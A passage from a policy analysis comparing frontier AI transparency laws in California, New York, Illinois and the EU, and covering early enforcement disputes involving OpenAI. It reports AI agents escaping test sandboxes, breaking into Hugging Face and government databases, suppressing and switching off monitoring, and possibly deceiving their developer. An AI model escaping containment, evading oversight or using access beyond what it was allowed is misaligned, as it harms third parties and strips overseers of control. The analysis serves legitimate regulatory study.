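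The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, order safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
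|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, or of models the EU designates |
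| Testing or disclosure | Disclosure, plus any tests the developer's framework promises | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit | Testing, including adversarial testing |
| Who sees the result | The public gets frameworks and model reports; the state gets incident reports and summaries on internal use | As in California | As in California; the public and the state also get the redacted audit | The EU AI Office; the public may get a summary |
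| Deadline | Model report by deployment; incidents within 15 days | Model report by deployment; incidents within 72 hours | Model report by deployment; incidents within 72 hours | Model Report around release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

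For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of sales. The EU maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. A developer might face several state penalties at once, although SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. Even so, delaying a major launch by a week to finish a proper report could easily cost more than the fine. The state laws must therefore depend heavily on developers' concern for their reputation or their reluctance to be sued by an attorney general.

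The penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but these clauses set no fine for those that don't.

### Whether developers should write their own rules

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Test results support this. At first, no model could solve AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but about a year later the best model could solve most of them. If a 2024 law had made those exercises the standard, it would now require a test that provides little information about the best models.

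The argument is weaker for rules that don't go out of date as quickly. Without choosing a benchmark, a legislature could require, for example, that testers be free to publish bad results or that the person who approves a release not be responsible for the launch date. Illinois has done something similar for auditors. The EU has put a general duty to test in the statute and left the methods to a code that is easier to revise.

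Disclosure rules also leave the release decision with the developer. The hypothetical biology company could truthfully report that two of its six testers had got past the filter, then sell the product without repairs. SB 53 would not stop it unless the company's own framework ruled out such a release. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have barred some releases, but a ban of that kind requires someone to decide when a risk is unreasonable, often with little evidence. A state that decided wrongly might keep a useful product off the market or officially approve a harmful one.

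CSIS, which favours building on the state laws, warns that the measures everyone accepts are a lowest common denominator. It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute finding that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A law that only requires companies to describe their tests may do little about a company that runs few. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should go further than SB 53. They want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

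California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their rules and follow them, but it gives no state agency the power to test a model and no longer requires an audit. Verification depends on whistleblowers, outside researchers and any investigation the Attorney General opens.

### Public or confidential evidence

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report red-team results to the government but not to the public. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish model reports but exempts incident reports and summaries about internal use from the state's public records law. Legislators explained that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The exemption may also encourage companies to be frank, since they have less to lose from admitting a failure to an official than to their customers.

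Confidential reports are useful only if someone competent reads them. California requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not their summaries on internal use. From January 2027, the office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised, combined form. This may be hard to do well because there are so few frontier developers. If the office reviewed two incidents in a year, it might be unable to describe them in enough detail to help other developers without revealing which companies were involved.

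New York's office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, so a specialist agency could examine them. An independent evaluator could also examine them and publish an opinion for the public, similar to the statements from outside bodies that STREAM suggests. But none of the three state laws requires anyone to publish an independent opinion on the confidential evidence about internal use.

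### Compute and revenue thresholds

A compute threshold is useful because developers can work out before training whether the law will apply, though outsiders often can't. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were above 10^26 operations, with around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, SB 53 would cover only OpenAI and xAI. Yet Anthropic publishes a framework about its legal duties, which suggests that it considers itself covered. Such estimates may miss models because developers disclose little about the computing they use, and the threshold also counts later training such as reinforcement learning.

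Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, performed very well even though it reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. New York's first draft would have covered some models distilled from larger ones (trained on a larger model's output), but legislators removed that provision. CSIS thinks the legislators recognised that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. In the EU, regulators can designate a model below the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature must pass a law to adopt them.

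Revenue thresholds protect small companies from paperwork they can't afford, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is or what resources its developer has. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models, and California would still require only the basic report, without a summary of the start-up's risk assessments.

The definition of harm narrows the state laws further. Catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 unrelated frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each incident would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. The laws also exclude risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, in line with the working group's advice on marginal risk. EU rules also require developers to assess the risks of large-scale manipulation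 and threats to fundamental rights, which are harder to define and measure.

### Duties before release

A report due on the day of deployment comes too late for anyone outside the company to influence the decision to deploy. It also doesn't cover models that never reach customers. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally. In California the developer can set its own schedule for the confidential summaries it sends the state, while in New York the state office must agree to the schedule.

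British MPs want to go much further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, finds that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. AISI relies on companies' cooperation, which guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a developer disagree about safety. The committee identifies ten gaps. Among other things, it wants a legal right of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

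A power to halt deployment would give AISI's findings a force they now lack. The quality of those findings would also matter much more, because a flawed test could block a product. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The UK could restrict sales at home but would find it harder to control how a foreign company trains a model or uses it internally. The committee is seeking evidence on a global convention, which it hopes the UK will secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government.

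### Federal pre-emption

Critics of the state laws want a single national rule. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer warns that a patchwork of costly local policies would hurt the United States in competing with China. He counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country and objects to California and New York setting policy for everyone else.

Most of those bills don't concern frontier models, and the three state laws that do are very similar. They use the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, and they require nearly the same contents in transparency reports. The main differences are the incident deadlines, the Illinois audit and the extra filings in New York and Illinois. A developer could meet the stricter version of each duty in every state. Thierer's objection would be stronger if other states chose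 different definitions, as a Michigan bill does by basing its thresholds on how much a developer spends on computing.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws. The United States still had no federal framework for frontier AI in June 2026, when CSIS finished its analysis.

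California and Illinois have prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also required independent audits. Both states have barred their cities and counties from passing separate rules for frontier developers.

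## Enforcing the duties: the first cases

The first disputes over the new transparency laws centre on OpenAI. A watchdog group accuses the company of ignoring its own safety framework, and California has sued it over the July break-in at Hugging Face. European regulators have begun to ask developers for information.

### Releases without a risk tier

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. OpenAI published the document it uses for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It covers four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It sorts models' abilities into tiers from 1 (least dangerous) to 3 (most dangerous).

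In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier in any category. The system cards instead used the older Preparedness Framework, under which Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them.

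OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The framework's text appears to weaken the accusation. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", whereas Forlini describes a promise to assess every new model in all four categories and assign a tier in each. OpenAI did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It set no tiers for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand. It also did not list the safeguards for each tier, although Forlini mentions such commitments.

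| Risk category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three; tiers 2 and 3 are defined by biological or chemical threats | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Partial, through the category for AI self-improvement |
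| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

OpenAI could therefore argue that it published the same ratings under other names. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks. The definitions of tier 3 and Critical are almost word for word the same, so a reader of the Astra card can work out the missing tier.

The argument fails for loss of control. A model belongs in tier 2 if it can match a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including chain-of-thought monitoring. It belongs in tier 3 if monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. The Astra card has a section on alignment, where OpenAI added a warning on September 9 that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. But readers can't tell which tier OpenAI thinks Astra is in, or whether OpenAI has decided.

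The Midas Project has a better argument under SB 53 than under the framework. SB 53 requires a large developer's public report to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI placed Astra in a tier for loss of control, that placement is almost certainly a result. If it did not, it must have judged a tier inappropriate or impracticable for a risk it had been warning the public about since July, and the state could reasonably ask why.

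The Midas Project can't take this to court itself because, as the law firm O'Melveny explains, enforcement is up to the attorney general. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The state sued OpenAI two months later, but over the Hugging Face incident.

### The argument over an "ambiguous" promise

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, when SB 53 had been in effect for about six weeks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first rated High for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

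OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

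Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders could not determine whether it had complied. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reason to want more than the company's own judgement, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods.

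OpenAI's clarification of the rule was also awkwardly timed, because it appeared in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose release depended on it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. A company that calls a change a clarification might avoid SB 53's duty to justify material changes publicly. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

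In July the two groups raised the Preparedness Framework again, telling Fortune (2026) that the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical. At that level, OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before it continues development. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it would have those safeguards in place before continuing.

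By then it was less clear that breaking this promise would break the law. In February the Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under California's SB 53. Since May, OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law, and has said the older document covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements. The newer one applies to models used only inside the company "in some cases". OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices, so a lawyer could still argue that both are binding. Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating them makes sense because the laws use their own definitions and the EU requires a document as well, but it lets a company keep its more ambitious promises outside the document that the state enforces.

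### A break-in below the reporting threshold

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. About 700 AI agents broke into another company without human instruction, but officials in Governor Newsom's administration concluded that the incident did not trigger the law, according to Mission Local. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, also reports that the incident fell outside the disclosure rules.

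Legislators had foreseen this kind of event. The definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in an analysis by the California State Assembly, includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the definition covers only risks of very severe harm, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The agents' conduct might have counted as deceiving their developer, the one kind of reportable incident that doesn't require actual harm, but the officials evidently did not think so.

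The gap made little practical difference in this incident. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, two days after an internal alarm led the company to its own agents, so a 15-day deadline would not have produced the news sooner. The gap matters more for incidents that attract less attention. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed later breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

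Without a high threshold, the state office might receive hundreds of trivial reports, such as failed attempts to leave a sandbox, and miss the serious ones. But a rule could exclude those attempts and still cover an agent that enters a stranger's computers.

OpenAI proposed something close to this in August, though it had opposed SB 53 before it became law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to require more than reporting. An amendment along these lines would have covered the agents' activity well before July. OpenAI was already building such monitoring,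 so the amendment would burden it less than it would a rival that had yet to start. The details therefore merit checking, though OpenAI's advantage is hardly a reason to reject the idea.

Calvin, a supporter of SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to prevent loss-of-control incidents. Another supporter, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that the bill would have brought state policy forward by about two years. It is uncertain whether an auditor would have prevented this break-in. OpenAI's own staff found the agents' message board but resumed testing because they did not understand its significance.

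### California's lawsuit

On August 4 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, a step that did not require an SB 53 violation. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) relies on facts already public, including press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices had also told reporters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, generating so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

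California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in San Francisco on November 16. Reuters describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

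According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is under SB 53, and neither Reuters nor IBTimes UK mentions that law in its account of the case. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over a breach of another statute.

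The state can challenge a misleading statement more easily under consumer law than under SB 53, which excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can generally win by showing that a statement was likely to mislead the public, whatever the company intended.

#### The state's evidence

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's technical report gives this some support, since an internal team knew by about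 late May that agents had reached the internet.

The state's case covers much more than Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one case, models allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that agents allegedly entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

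In the complaint, Bonta calls OpenAI's public promises about safety and security deceptive and uses the company's later admissions as evidence that they were untrue. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives two examples of these admissions. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

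The Frontier Governance Framework contains a statement about security that could cause trouble in such a case. OpenAI writes that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning that the models can't freely connect to outside systems. The company could defend this as true because the agents had no direct internet access and got out through a flaw in a shared service. A plaintiff could reply that readers would think the restriction worked. The plaintiff could also reply that OpenAI knew of the internet access by around the end of the month in which it published the framework.

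The state also says OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, the complaint describes OpenAI's responses to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

#### OpenAI's defence and what is at stake

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing when agents go against instructions. OpenAI published that framework on September 16 and promised to err on the side of transparency, according to Reuters.

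Other companies have had similar failures. Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations during tests, and Bonta told TheWrap in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. Such failures are relevant to whether OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable by industry standards, but they don't make its statements accurate.

In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. But in red teaming, a developer often has to test a model without its usual safeguards to find out how dangerous it is. A court that treated the mere testing of a dangerous model as a nuisance would discourage the work that safety laws call for. Although some of its language is broader, the state objects only to testing without proper containment and oversight. A developer could meet that objection by isolating its tests better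 and stopping them when alarms go off.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted 100,000 misleading communications to the public, the total would be $500 million. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order safer testing. Such an order could matter more than the money, because SB 53 gives no official the power to dictate how a company tests its models.

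The claims remain unproven, and IBTimes UK reported after the filing that no court had ruled on them.

### The EU's first information requests

The EU AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, within four weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Accounts differ on whether the date was August 24 or August 29.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer without accusing it of wrongdoing. The demand can cover the documents the developer must keep about a model and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state its purpose, list what it wants and set a deadline. A developer that refuses, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine even if it has broken no other rule. California's complaint about OpenAI's subpoena responses shows why such a penalty is useful, although the threat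 of a fine doesn't guarantee a candid reply.

The AI Office is also better placed than the public to resolve some of the disputes in California. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU Code and must give the office a Model Report for each model the Code covers. The office could check the report on Astra to see whether OpenAI ever assigned the model a tier for loss of control. It could also ask whether OpenAI revised its report on GPT-5.6 because of the Hugging Face incident, since one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, later went on sale. Under OpenAI's framework, a serious incident can be a reason for such a revision.

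The public may learn little from these exchanges. EU law requires officials to protect trade secrets, and a developer can correct a weak report before anyone outside the office knows about it. Correcting reports privately may be the quickest way to fix a problem, but it gives other developers no precedent to follow.

### The incentives for developers

Under SB 53, specific promises are the easiest to enforce. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days and to reassess the whole document at least once every 12 months. An investigator could check both promises by comparing dates. But OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, so it could release a model without consulting any of them and not contradict that statement.

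The two Midas Project disputes suggest that companies may respond by wording their commitments more loosely, since OpenAI's defence in both depended on loose or ambiguous wording. If the hypothetical biology company replaced its promise of outside biologists with one of "appropriate expert testing", it might keep hiring the same six people, but customers and regulators could no longer tell when it stopped.

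Johnston draws a different conclusion. He told Nolan that SB 53 requires so little that violating it would be "especially embarrassing", because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and change it when necessary. On this view, a developer does not need vague language because it can revise a specific promise that no longer suits it. But the developer must publicly justify each material revision, and a company in the middle of a launch may prefer wording vague enough that it never needs revising.

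Other rules limit how vague a framework can be, including New York's demand for detail and the EU Code's requirements for the contents of a signatory's framework. Vagueness is also less useful against a consumer-protection claim. If a company tells the public that it tests its models safely but gives no particulars, that statement may be harder to defend than a precise account of its sandbox and the sandbox's known weaknesses. But courts often treat very general boasts as sales talk that nobody would rely on, so a developer's lawyers could steer it towards statements too empty to mislead anyone.

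Enforcement may also make developers less candid. Bonta used OpenAI's October report and November research against the company, so another developer might decide not to publish similar findings. That would be a serious loss because California's approach, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, depends on companies disclosing evidence that others can check.

This worry has two partial answers. First, admissions did the most damage where they contradicted earlier assurances, so a company can protect itself by making its promises match what its staff know. Second, silence is also risky, because the same facts can come out later through a subpoena or an employee, and the company will then look as if it had hidden them. Still, a developer with an unflattering result knows that disclosing it will be embarrassing now, while withholding it may never be. A court could encourage disclosure by setting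 lower penalties for incidents that a company disclosed promptly and in full.
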